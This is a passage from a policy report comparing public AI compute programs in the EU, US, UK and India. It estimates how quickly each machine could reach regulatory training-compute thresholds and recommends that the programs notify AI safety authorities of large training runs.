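Users of the AI Factories generally agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that publicize the results, and submit a report when their allocation ends. These conditions don't require the user or the computing center to tell the AI Office about a large training run.

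The report is usually due within three months of the end of the project. The University of Stuttgart warns its researchers that a team that misses the deadline may lose the chance to apply again. But even a punctual report arrives too late to help much with safety oversight. A company with a one-year Large Scale allocation could finish a model in the first month and describe the work to EuroHPC 14 months later. By then it might have released the model and trained a successor elsewhere.

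The centers know more than these reports contain. They have to count GPU-hours to hold each project to its allocation, and they control the accounts. At Vega, a EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, support staff install each external user's access key and stop accepting jobs when the project ends, according to IZUM's *EuroHPC access*. The AI Office would have to ask for this information, and would first need a reason to suspect that a particular project was large enough to matter.

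### From GPU-hours to the threshold

JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. At 40% utilization it can deliver:

24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10^18 operations a second

Dividing 10^25 by this figure gives about 1.04 million seconds, or 12 days. The next table compares JUPITER with the minimum sizes of the planned AI gigafactories, much larger sites that EuroHPC hopes to open in two phases.

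| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Medium gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| Medium gigafactory, second phase | 75,000 | 4 days | 39 days |
| Large gigafactory, second phase | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

These times are for a single user running the whole machine, which shared facilities rarely allow. The access modes give a better idea of what a start-up could do. The Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 chips for three months. On H100-class chips, that provides 7 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. No one can come near 10^25 through Fast Lane or the smaller Playground allocations, so a safety check on those users would waste time.

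EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes Large Scale as a mode for projects above 50,000 GPU-hours and gives no upper limit. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million GPU-hours, 140 times that minimum.

JUPITER offers about 210 million GPU-hours a year. If EuroHPC controls half of them and sets aside the full 30% of its half for industry, industry gets about 32 million GPU-hours, enough for 4.5 × 10^25 operations. One start-up could cross the European threshold with less than a quarter of JUPITER's industrial time for the year, but even the full amount would not reach 10^26. An award large enough to cross the threshold would be unusual, and the reviewers would certainly notice it, but they would not learn from the published conditions that it has any significance under the AI Act.

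A model that crosses the threshold is harder to notice when its compute comes from several smaller awards. Under the AI Act, all the compute that goes into a model counts toward the threshold, wherever the developer obtained it. A team could use 3 million GPU-hours from EuroHPC, 2 million from the host country's share of a machine and 2 million from a commercial cloud. The developer would know that the total had reached the threshold, but none of the three suppliers would.

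### Models that Europeans have trained on public machines

Several European groups have already trained language models on public supercomputers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites BigScience, an international research collaboration that used publicly granted machines and released its models under open licenses. BLOOM is the best known of these models. The table gives compute estimates for BLOOM and four later models, calculated as six times the published number of parameters times the published number of training tokens.

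| Model | Public machine | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion, 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Poro 34B | LUMI, Finland | 34 billion, 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 2% |
| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 9 billion, 4 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 2% |
| ALIA-40B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 40 billion, about 9 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | About 20% |
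| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion, 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | About 60% |

LUMI and MareNostrum 5 belong to EuroHPC, while Jean Zay and Alps are national machines. All five models fall below the 10^25 threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk applies to none of them. Apertus comes closest. It would have crossed the threshold if its developers had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and 24 trillion would not be unusual for a model of that size.

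The figures for the EuroHPC models are low partly because the machines available at the time were smaller. MareNostrum 5 has 4,480 H100-generation chips and would need about two months at full capacity to reach 10^25. JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, has more than five times as many chips. A project like ALIA-40B would slightly exceed the threshold if it used the same fraction of JUPITER for the same number of days.

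Start-ups have used these machines too. Mistral, now the best-known French AI company, thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for help with its first model in 2023. The model had 7 billion parameters. Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens, but even 10 trillion would put training at about 4 × 10^23 operations, far below the 10^25 threshold. A public machine can evidently support a company that later trains much larger models elsewhere, so a record of the company's early owners and projects could be useful even when its public allocation is small.

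### The gigafactories: a plan with no sites yet

In late 2025 the EU was planning five gigafactories with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025). The tender that opened in July 2026 allows up to seven, four medium-sized and three large, but they would start much smaller. A medium site needs only 25,000 H100-equivalents in its first phase, about as many as JUPITER has now.

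No one had won a contract by early December 2026. Bids were due on November 12, but the organizers extended the deadline a week beforehand, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists December 3, 2026, and February 4, 2027. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, which will be difficult if it accepts bids until February. The winners have up to 18 months from signing to open their sites, so the first sites are unlikely to operate before the second half of 2028.

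The Union will not own these sites. Each would cost at least €4–5 billion, and a consortium of companies, investors and possibly public bodies would raise the money and run the site as a business. EuroHPC and the participating countries would commit in advance to buying computing time for five years. The Union has €1 billion for this in its current budget. A further €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not yet agreed on. At each site, the Union's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match them.

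These terms give the public buyers a modest share of each machine. For a large site in its first phase, the Union and the participating countries would together spend about €400 million over five years. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, that buys 40 million hours a year, or about 11% of what 40,000 chips can supply. The first contracts reserve 40% of the public time at large sites for ready-made AI services. The remaining 24 million hours a year would provide about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, enough for a few training runs just above the European threshold.

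The operators have to sell the rest, and the tender lets large international cloud companies rent it. These "anchor customers" may run their part of the machine themselves, outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the companies with enough demand to make such a site profitable are likely to be those whose dominance the Union wants to reduce. The program would then do less to reduce concentration, because a few familiar companies might control much of the machine time even though the operators were new. Such a site would also be more complicated to oversee than an ordinary cloud, because its operator and the cloud company would each hold part of the information about a customer.

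### Screening for foreign interests

The tender deals with part of this problem by requiring the operator to screen all requests for access. The duty extends to capacity that a cloud company rents and resells. This customer check is broader than the one the Union applies to its AI Factories. It also covers domestic users, whom the American proposal of January 2024 largely exempted.

The tender is much clearer about foreign influence than about dangerous uses of AI. The operator needs approval from the Public Governance Body that oversees the site for any agreement with a user from outside the Union that might threaten the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The body will also monitor the types of users and the operator's screening methods. A French start-up that wants to train a model to find software vulnerabilities would not need the body's approval, though the operator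 would have to screen its request.

The tender leaves bidders to propose their own methods for screening customers. It is stricter about a consortium's lead company, which must declare its owners through every layer and show that Europeans control it. Screening quality has little effect on who wins, because it is one of several items in a category worth 15 of 100 technical points, and technical points make up 40% of the first-stage score. A bidder with a weak screening plan could easily make up the lost points with a better power supply.

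American export rules may push operators to do more. To comply with the November rule on remote access, the operator of a site with Nvidia chips would have to find out whether its larger customers are Chinese-owned. The tender awards points for complying with export controls, and it requires operators to keep logs and other operational data inside the Union and protect them from unauthorized foreign access. The records would therefore be under European jurisdiction if the AI Office needed them.

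### The missing notice to the AI Office

The tender requires gigafactories to comply with the AI Act and suggests that they sell auditing tools to help customers comply. Its provisions on security, user access and public oversight do not require the operator to tell the AI Office when a customer receives enough compute to cross the 10^25 threshold. A developer that ignored its own duty to notify the office could finish a training run that large in a few days at a full-sized site, less than the two weeks the law allows for the notice.

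The public buyers will often know about such a run in advance. For exceptionally heavy work, they can ask an operator for "a single, undivided allocation", which the operator must try to provide. The tender gives training large foundation models as an example of such work. Someone in a public authority would have to decide that a project should get most of a very large computer for several days, and could send the AI Office a copy of the request with very little extra work.

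The same would work for the AI Factories. EuroHPC could add a question to the Large Scale and research applications, asking whether the applicant expects the finished model to exceed 10^25 operations, including compute from other sources. If the applicant answers yes, EuroHPC would send the answer to the AI Office with the applicant's name and the planned dates. The Commission is a member of EuroHPC's governing board and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so this should be easier to arrange than persuading private cloud companies to report on their customers.

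The answer could still be false or mistaken. EuroHPC could compare it with the hours the project used and look more closely at any project above, say, 3 million GPU-hours. That corresponds to about 4 × 10^25 operations on newer chips at full efficiency, but only 4 × 10^24 on an H100 at 40% utilization.

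## The US National AI Research Resource: allocations, reports and size

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main public compute program in the United States, has far less computing power to give away than EuroHPC. It offers American researchers and teachers free time on university supercomputers, along with credits for commercial clouds and AI models. In return, it asks them for more information about themselves and their work than a cloud company normally gets from a customer.

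### From a task force to an operations center

A federal task force started planning the program in 2020. It recommended the NAIRR in a report of January 24, 2023, according to the bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, then launched a pilot under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. That order also introduced the 10^26 reporting threshold for developers, a requirement that ended when President Trump revoked the order. The pilot, which spreads compute more widely, kept running after the revocation, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

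The NAIRR pilot opened on January 24, 2024, with 11 federal agencies and 25 outside partners (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*). In its first 18 months it served just over 400 research teams and educators. After two and a half years it had served about 900 (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). NSF reports over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners.

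The pilot was due to end in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center to run the resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and NSF will pay up to $35 million over five years.

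The center's job is mostly coordination. Under NSF's 2025 call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, it must build a single web portal, support users and gradually take over allocations from the pilot's teams. It may not use the money to buy or run the computers that researchers work on, and it doesn't choose which computers join the program.

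The call also makes the center responsible for "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" but does not define "appropriate", so the center could introduce a check on large training runs. It has time to add one, because its plan for handling allocations is due a year after the award, or around September 2027. However, the success measures NSF suggests include numbers of users, geographic reach, patents, start-ups and papers at leading AI conferences. Reporting on these would give the center no particular reason to add up the operations used to train a model.

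### Hubs that bring their own machines

NSF is also starting a $100 million program of regional hubs. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) invites groups of universities, preferably with state governments, companies and charities, to set up shared computing for a state or region. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4–12 million each. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026.

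The money pays for technical staff, coordination and teaching. Each group must fund its own machines or cloud services, so neither the hubs program nor the operations center will pay for the chips that researchers use. According to NSF's announcement, companies including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell intend to support participants.

A hub that buys its own machines becomes a new compute provider, and there could soon be several. Each will decide how its members apply for time. NSF expects the hubs to engage with the NAIRR and encourages them to connect their machines to national networks, but it applies only its standard award and reporting conditions. A state that already plans a public cloud, as California does with CalCompute, could presumably build a hub around it. The country might then have ten public providers, each with its own application form, and an authority looking for one large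 project would have to ask each provider.

### An allocation from application to final report

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as of January 2026. The project must involve AI, and everyone on the team must work through an eligible organization physically based in the United States. Companies may qualify in some cases. Most machines are open to foreign citizens, though a few federal facilities restrict access.

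The team leader submits a proposal of up to three pages with the scientific goal, any funding for the work, and an estimate of the computing needed, in units such as GPU-hours, model tokens or dollars of cloud credit. Applicants must show how they calculated the estimate. They also list the name, title, affiliation and role of every team member, including students.

At least two reviewers assess each proposal on six criteria: fit with the program's priorities, readiness, technical feasibility, need, the team's experience and the resource estimate. None of the criteria covers whether the results could be dangerous. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests submitted by the 15th of a month normally get a decision by the end of the next month.

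A committee then matches the successful projects to machines, and it can change the size of an allocation or move a project to another machine. Every organization that supplies resources, including the private companies, has a representative on the committee. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the private partners. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks after the award. The program publishes the project leader's name and information about the allocation.

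Beginners can instead request a small start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months on a single machine. The program caps the amount and decides on requests within two weeks, according to slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025).

The reporting rules are clearest in the instructions for the pilot's first call, in early 2024. The NAIRR Pilot expected project leaders to send updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, followed by a three-page final report. Projects could last six months at the time; they can now last 12, and leaders still have to report on their progress. The one-month update is an advantage over EuroHPC's usual single report at the end because, though brief, it gives staff an early chance to notice that a project has changed direction.

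The program also collects usage figures that don't depend on researchers' own accounts. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance*, a working group "coordinates resource usage reporting", so staff can compare what a project used with what it was allocated.

The first call also stated that "all project results must be open and publishable", and the current rules require teams to make their research products openly available. These requirements help an overseer find out what a project produced, but they could also oblige a team to release something harmful, such as a model that turns out to be good at finding flaws in software. A sensible program's terms would let a team delay or limit a release on safety grounds.

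### What the program learns that a cloud company doesn't

The next table compares a NAIRR research allocation on a university machine with an ordinary contract between an American customer and an American cloud company.

| Question | NAIRR allocation | Commercial cloud contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the machine? | Every team member, by name, affiliation and role | The account holder and whoever pays |
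| How much are they using? | Hours requested, awarded and used | Chip-hours, recorded as the customer uses them |
| For what? | A written plan that at least two reviewers have read | A rough idea of the type of job |
| What came out? | Progress reports, a final report and open results | Nothing, unless the customer chooses to share it |
| Who is told, and when? | Program staff during and after the project, and the public through the list of awards | Usually nobody outside the company |

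The written plan is probably the most useful of these for safety. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and in a usage log the job looks like any other fine-tuning. A reviewer who has read the plan knows whether the team said it would do this. Even a false plan is useful, because investigators can compare it with the work the team did.

Proposals for teaching allocations require less detail about users. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students who each need a GPU for 20 hours. The proposal lists the instructors and teaching assistants, but the program doesn't require biographies of the students. Requiring less information seems reasonable here, because the class would perform only about 1.3 × 10^21 operations even if every student had a whole A100.

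The program has less information than a cloud company would about work run on its partners' machines. In January 2026, Microsoft, IBM and its partners, and Voltage Park, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, offered cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models. A project could have GPU-hours on a university machine, dollars of credit at Microsoft and tokens from OpenAI. Nobody could total that project's computing without knowing the chips and prices behind the credit and tokens.

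The national program also sees less of the work in progress, because it relies on usage figures and occasional updates, while the center that runs a supercomputer can watch jobs as they run. If someone at the Texas center notices an odd job, the national program's staff will learn of it only if that person decides to tell them.

Neither the published conditions for users nor the call for the operations center requires anyone to report projects to a safety authority. The natural recipient of such reports would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models. Cloud companies don't have to report their American customers' projects either, but a reporting requirement would be easier to introduce for the National AI Research Resource, because the government pays for much of the program and already sets conditions on its use.

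### How far the machines are from a threshold

Vista, at the Texas center, has 608 H100-class chips, more than any other machine in the program. At 40% utilization it delivers:

608 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^17 operations a second

At this rate, Vista would take about 41 million seconds, or nearly 16 months, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. An allocation lasts at most 12 months, so even a team that had the whole machine for the full period would fall short. A more plausible large award, equal to one week of the entire machine, would provide about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1.5% of the threshold.

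Five systems on the January 2026 list have H100-class chips, 1,360 in total. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) estimated the whole program's capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. They equate this with about 5,000 H100s, though at 10^15 operations a second per chip it equals about 3,800. Either figure is less than a thousandth of what the five large AI developers were using at the end of 2025. Nagar and Eaves consider the program's capacity too small for the country's researchers.

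Dividing the full capacity among the roughly 360 projects that the program has taken on each year would give each project about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The true average must be lower, because some of these machines also serve other programs.

The Energy Department's machines are much larger. In October 2025 the department announced Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000, both for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If these chips perform like the B200, each does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.25 times as fast as an H100.

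| System | Chips | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 608 H100-class | 16 months | 13 years |
| Five H100-class systems together | 1,360 | 7 months | 6 years |
| Whole NAIRR pilot, 2025 estimate | Mixed | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| Equinox, as announced | 10,000 Blackwell | 13 days | 4 months |
| Solstice, as announced | 100,000 Blackwell | 31 hours | 13 days |

A single user of Solstice could therefore cross California's threshold in two weeks. Researchers mostly get access to the Energy Department's largest computers through separate programs, such as INCITE, which awards time on Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The January list of NAIRR resources included only one of the department's systems, a small testbed of experimental AI chips at Argonne.

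This division may not last. Bruch reports that the operations center is meant to support the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI, by helping more researchers get the computing they need. The Texas center also leads a larger NSF facility that its director expects NAIRR users to need for work "at scale". A machine with ten times Vista's chips would reach 10^25 operations in about seven weeks, well within the length of a normal project. The three-page proposal is fine for an award of 10^23 operations, but for a hundred times as much, the program ought to ask who else is supplying compute for the same model, what tests the team will run before releasing it, and whether CAISI knows about it.

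### What happened to the priority for safety research

The pilot's first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Examples included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them against attack, and finding ways to ensure that a model "obeys safety guarantees". Health, the environment and education came second. The call covered a few machines run with NSF and Energy Department funding, according to Stanford Research Computing, and drew more than 150 proposals by March 2024. In July 2024 the White House said that early projects would work on AI safety, deepfake detection and medical diagnosis.

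It is harder to say how much safety research the program produced, because NSF's headline totals don't separate safety projects from the rest. An outsider could count the safety projects using the title and abstract that the program publishes for each project.

The priority remains in a weaker form. In January 2026 the first of six focus areas combined AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". The other five were automation, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and models, and training. The same phrase appears in one of the NAIRR's four overall goals, so the operations center has to measure its success against it. A safety researcher still has a good chance of fitting the criteria, but now competes on equal terms with a team that wants AI to design new materials. Under the first call, the materials team would have had to wait. The regional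 hubs have no comparable goal for safety research.

This seems a loss, because a project that tests existing models for dangerous abilities, or studies how they represent information, can often do useful work with only 10^21 or 10^22 operations. The program could support hundreds of such projects a year without creating anything a threshold was meant to cover.

### Does donated cloud help the wrong companies?

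The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups in New York, argued in 2021, while the task force was still at work, that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies whose dominance it was supposed to offset. Researchers would learn one company's tools and build their software around them. When the free credits ran out, their universities would become paying customers.

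NSF essentially answers that the partnership has made possible work that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. The program also has its own university machines, and its private partners include smaller companies such as Voltage Park and the chip makers Cerebras and Groq. Researchers who don't want commercial credits can choose to apply for government-funded machines alone.

At the pilot's size, the effect on the cloud market must be tiny. The criticism is more convincing when applied to the research itself. Researchers who want OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models can't use the option to stay hidden from private partners, so the company may learn about a study before it begins. Donors also decide how long their offers last, and by January 2026 Amazon, Google and Nvidia had all paused their cloud contributions. That doesn't look much like a campaign to capture academic customers,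 but it shows that the program can't rely on donations when it makes plans.

Donated cloud time has one advantage for oversight. If Congress ever extended customer checks to American users, the checks would automatically cover a researcher on Microsoft's machines. This is a weak reason to prefer donations, because the government could get the same benefit by buying cloud time through open competition and requiring usage reports in the contract. The companies would then have less say over who used it.

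### Bills to make the program permanent

Congress has not yet passed a law establishing the NAIRR. Members first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would do so, in July 2023. House members introduced a new version in March 2025, and four senators introduced a companion bill in April 2026. The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists no further action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

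As introduced, the House bill would set aside a significant percentage of the computing for projects on safety, ethics and security, according to The Lobby News' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). That would help safety research more than the current focus areas do. The text that the House Science Committee took up in June would also require the operator to hire experts in fields that include data science, privacy, ethics and civil rights, but not AI safety.

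The Senate bill is more specific about who the users are. Its text would limit access to people based in the United States with ties to eligible organizations. According to PolicyRisk's summary, small businesses would qualify only if they had received federal funding, and employees of certain foreign governments could not use the program. The program's managers would have to follow national guidance on research security. As with Europe's gigafactories, the provisions on foreign influence are more developed than any on dangerous models.

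Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would put both the NAIRR and CAISI into law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would let the NAIRR accept private gifts of cash, services and property, which could increase its dependence on donors. The draft would also override many state AI laws, possibly including California's threshold. But because it covers both bodies, it would be a convenient place to require the NAIRR to notify CAISI before giving any project enough compute for a run of, for example, 10^24 operations. A run of that size would take seven weeks on the whole of Vista, so the requirement would affect almost none of today's users.

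## Britain and India: one public machine, or subsidized hours from many companies

The US program brings together university machines, federal laboratories and donated cloud credits. Britain and India have chosen simpler designs that are nearly opposites. Britain puts most of its public AI computing into one large machine in Bristol, with another in Cambridge. In India, users approved by the government rent chips from private companies, and the government pays part of the bill. Both governments approve users centrally, which considerably reduces the added difficulty of overseeing the customers of ten or more companies rather than two public machines.

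### Isambard-AI and the planned expansion

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers. Its main machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and the University of Bristol operates it. A GH200 joins an H100-class processor to a conventional one, so at 40% utilization the whole machine delivers:

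5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second

A single user with all of Isambard-AI would need about 53 days to reach 10^25 operations, the European threshold, and almost 18 months to reach 10^26. The smaller run would take about 7 million GPU-hours, or 15% of the machine's annual capacity.

The second machine, Zenith, is newer. In October 2026 it replaced Dawn, a Cambridge system with 1,024 Intel chips, in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call for applications from UKRI, the national research funder. The government had put £36 million into AMD chips to increase the Cambridge center's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

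The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by DSIT, the science ministry that then ran the program, commits over £1 billion to expanding the AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. Divided among Isambard-AI's chips, 21 exaFLOPS is about 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. That is roughly four times each chip's 16-bit speed, so the official figure is evidently based on faster, less precise arithmetic. The expanded AIRR would therefore be equivalent to about 109,000 of these chips. If they were all in one place, they could perform 10^25 operations in under three days and 10^26 in about four weeks.

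Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to use a mixture of public supercomputers, located at more than one site, and rented cloud services. It may let private partners operate some of the machines. In July 2026 it was looking for a site for another supercomputer, according to its *AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* (2026).

### Routes to an allocation

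The table draws on the government's guidance, a UKRI call for scientific projects, and the operator's summary, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The last row comes from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The shares assume H100-class chips at 40% utilization.

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per award | Largest award as a share of 10^25 |
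|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other bodies | Up to 10,000 in 3 months | 0.1% |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 in 3 months | 0.3% |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams | 50,000–150,000 in 6 months | 2% |
| AI for Science | Projects in priority sciences | 200,000–1 million in 6 months | 14% |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority sciences | 50,000–1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | 20% |
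| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by a state investment fund | Up to 1 million | 14% |

No single award comes near the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI for Science call had an indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours for all its projects together, only slightly more than one run of that size would use. Most users need far less. According to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 GPU-hours on the first part of the machine in early 2025. That averages about 1,700 hours each.

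The awards may grow, however. In its allocation principles, DSIT favours "big bets over small wins" and says it won't spread capacity thinly. A team with a twentieth of the capacity planned for 2030 would have as many chips as the whole of Isambard-AI has now. Concentrating capacity is reasonable for a country that wants important research from a limited budget, but it makes the question of large training runs much more pressing than the current awards do.

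A team could also combine awards. UKRI sets no limit on how many Gateway applications a researcher may submit, as long as each stands alone. Reaching 10^25 would take about 700 Gateway awards, which is impractical, but only five of the largest AI Open Access awards. A start-up could add commercial cloud time to its Sovereign AI hours. Besides UKRI, the state investment fund awards large blocks from its own share of the machine.

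### What applicants disclose

The leader of a Gateway project must have a contract with a British organization that runs past the end of the project. Every team member needs an official e-mail address that identifies them by name, and UKRI rejects Gmail accounts. Applicants describe the work, its expected outputs and how it supports government priorities. A staff member gives each proposal a light review, and when there are too many good ones, UKRI chooses partly at random. The criteria don't include whether the results could be dangerous.

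Because free computing counts as a subsidy, companies must also declare earlier subsidies and list the project's costs. For industrial research, free computing can cover at most 70% of a small company's project costs and 50% of a large company's. If 10,000 GPU-hours are worth $20,000, a small company must therefore show about $8,600 in other spending. Officials designed these rules to prevent unfair competition, but the rules also produce some of the records needed for a customer check. Those records may reveal a parent company, since some definitions of a small company count the firms that own it.

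UKRI expects projects to follow its principles on trusted research, which include due diligence on international collaborators. All projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

The program is well placed to count hours. Applications go through one website, AIRRPortal, and its designers planned for the Bristol and Cambridge sites to report each project's usage to the officials who allocate time. An official could then see a team's combined use of both machines. The design doesn't automatically link a professor's university project to the same professor's start-up, but someone could make the link by comparing the two sets of names.

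### The AI Security Institute is a user

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

DSIT's roadmap guarantees the institute dedicated time on the AIRR but doesn't specify a percentage or a number of chips. The institute decides how to divide that time among its projects. DSIT expects it to evaluate models, analyze the risks of frontier AI and carry out red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This is valuable for safety because the institute can study models whose parameters are public without asking any company for machines or permission. Davies and Vipra also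 list AI safety research among the purposes that publicly provided AI machines serve well.

The arrangement gives the institute no information about other users' work. UKRI shares Gateway applications with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has taken over the program, so that BIST can help assess them. Neither UKRI's terms nor DSIT's commitment gives the institute a role in that assessment. The institute appears to be only a user of the machine, and would learn of another user's training run only if someone at UKRI, BIST or Bristol chose to tell it.

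This would be easy to change. The institute depends on companies' goodwill because the companies own their models and machines, but here the government is giving away the computing and can set the terms. BIST could notify the institute whenever a project's total awards pass 700,000 GPU-hours, about 10^24 operations. Almost all current projects would fall below that threshold.

The institute could receive notices even though it competes with other users for computing time, because a notice doesn't give it a veto over their projects. Sovereign AI is in a more awkward position because it both invests in start-ups and gives them compute. The fund gains financially if they release successful models quickly, which is a good reason for someone outside it to know what they are training.

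### How India chose its providers

India's electronics ministry created a division, IndiaAI, to run the country's national AI program, the IndiaAI Mission. In August 2024 the division invited companies to offer AI services on chips they owned or managed. Nineteen companies applied, and IndiaAI asked 13 of them to make presentations, according to a press release by IndiaAI (2025). For each type of chip, IndiaAI admitted the lowest bidder first and let the others join if they matched that bidder's price. Contracts last 36 months, according to IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024).

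The qualified bidders offered 18,693 chips, well above the target of 10,000. A government answer in the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), put the average price at ₹115.85 an hour, about $1.33 at the time and 42% below the market price. The more powerful chips averaged ₹150. According to a later answer in the Rajya Sabha, companies had agreed by March 2025 to supply 14,517 chips at the lowest bids, and the government would pay up to 40% of an eligible user's costs. With the full subsidy, a user would pay about ₹70 an hour at the average price. The pool later passed 34,000 chips, according to IndiaAI.

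Prices vary widely around those averages. In March 2026 the program's portal listed a server with eight A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour on demand, or nearly ₹400 a chip, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026).

India's supply is also more concentrated than the number of providers suggests. *Union Government to Launch IndiaAI Compute Portal to Propel AI Development*, from the Indian accountants' institute ICAI, describes an initial group of ten companies. One of them, Yotta, contributed 9,216 chips, about half of the first offer. Its 8,192 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 35 days, less time than all of Isambard-AI would need.

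### From a government login to a subsidized bill

Inc42 reported from the original tender that IndiaAI, not the companies, decides who can use the scheme. Applicants log in through a government digital identity service and upload documents, which an official checks. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* lists the evidence accepted from each kind of user. For example, a researcher can show a citation record, and a start-up can show official recognition, which requires it to describe its business, team and funding. These checks establish identity more firmly than a work e-mail address does, although the criteria don't cover who ultimately owns a company.

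The user then submits a project proposal with a technical approach, an expected impact and a list of the services needed. IndiaAI explains that the portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, while a committee reviews larger ones. Automatic approval is a reasonable way to save time, since 5,000 hours on an H100 provide only about 7 × 10^21 operations. But a team could use those hours to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model without anyone having read its plan. Under Britain's light review, a person would at least see the plan.

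After approval, the user deals with the company that owns the chips, which measures the use and sends the bills. The user pays whatever the subsidy doesn't cover. IndiaAI pays its share for services "utilised" by approved projects, according to tender terms quoted by Business Standard. It therefore needs evidence of use as well as its own record of approvals. The company still has the more detailed records, including those for any computing time the user bought outside the scheme.

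*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) also lists preventing resale among India's conditions. This matters for oversight because if a verified user resold subsidized hours, the government would not know who was actually running the job.

### The largest grants

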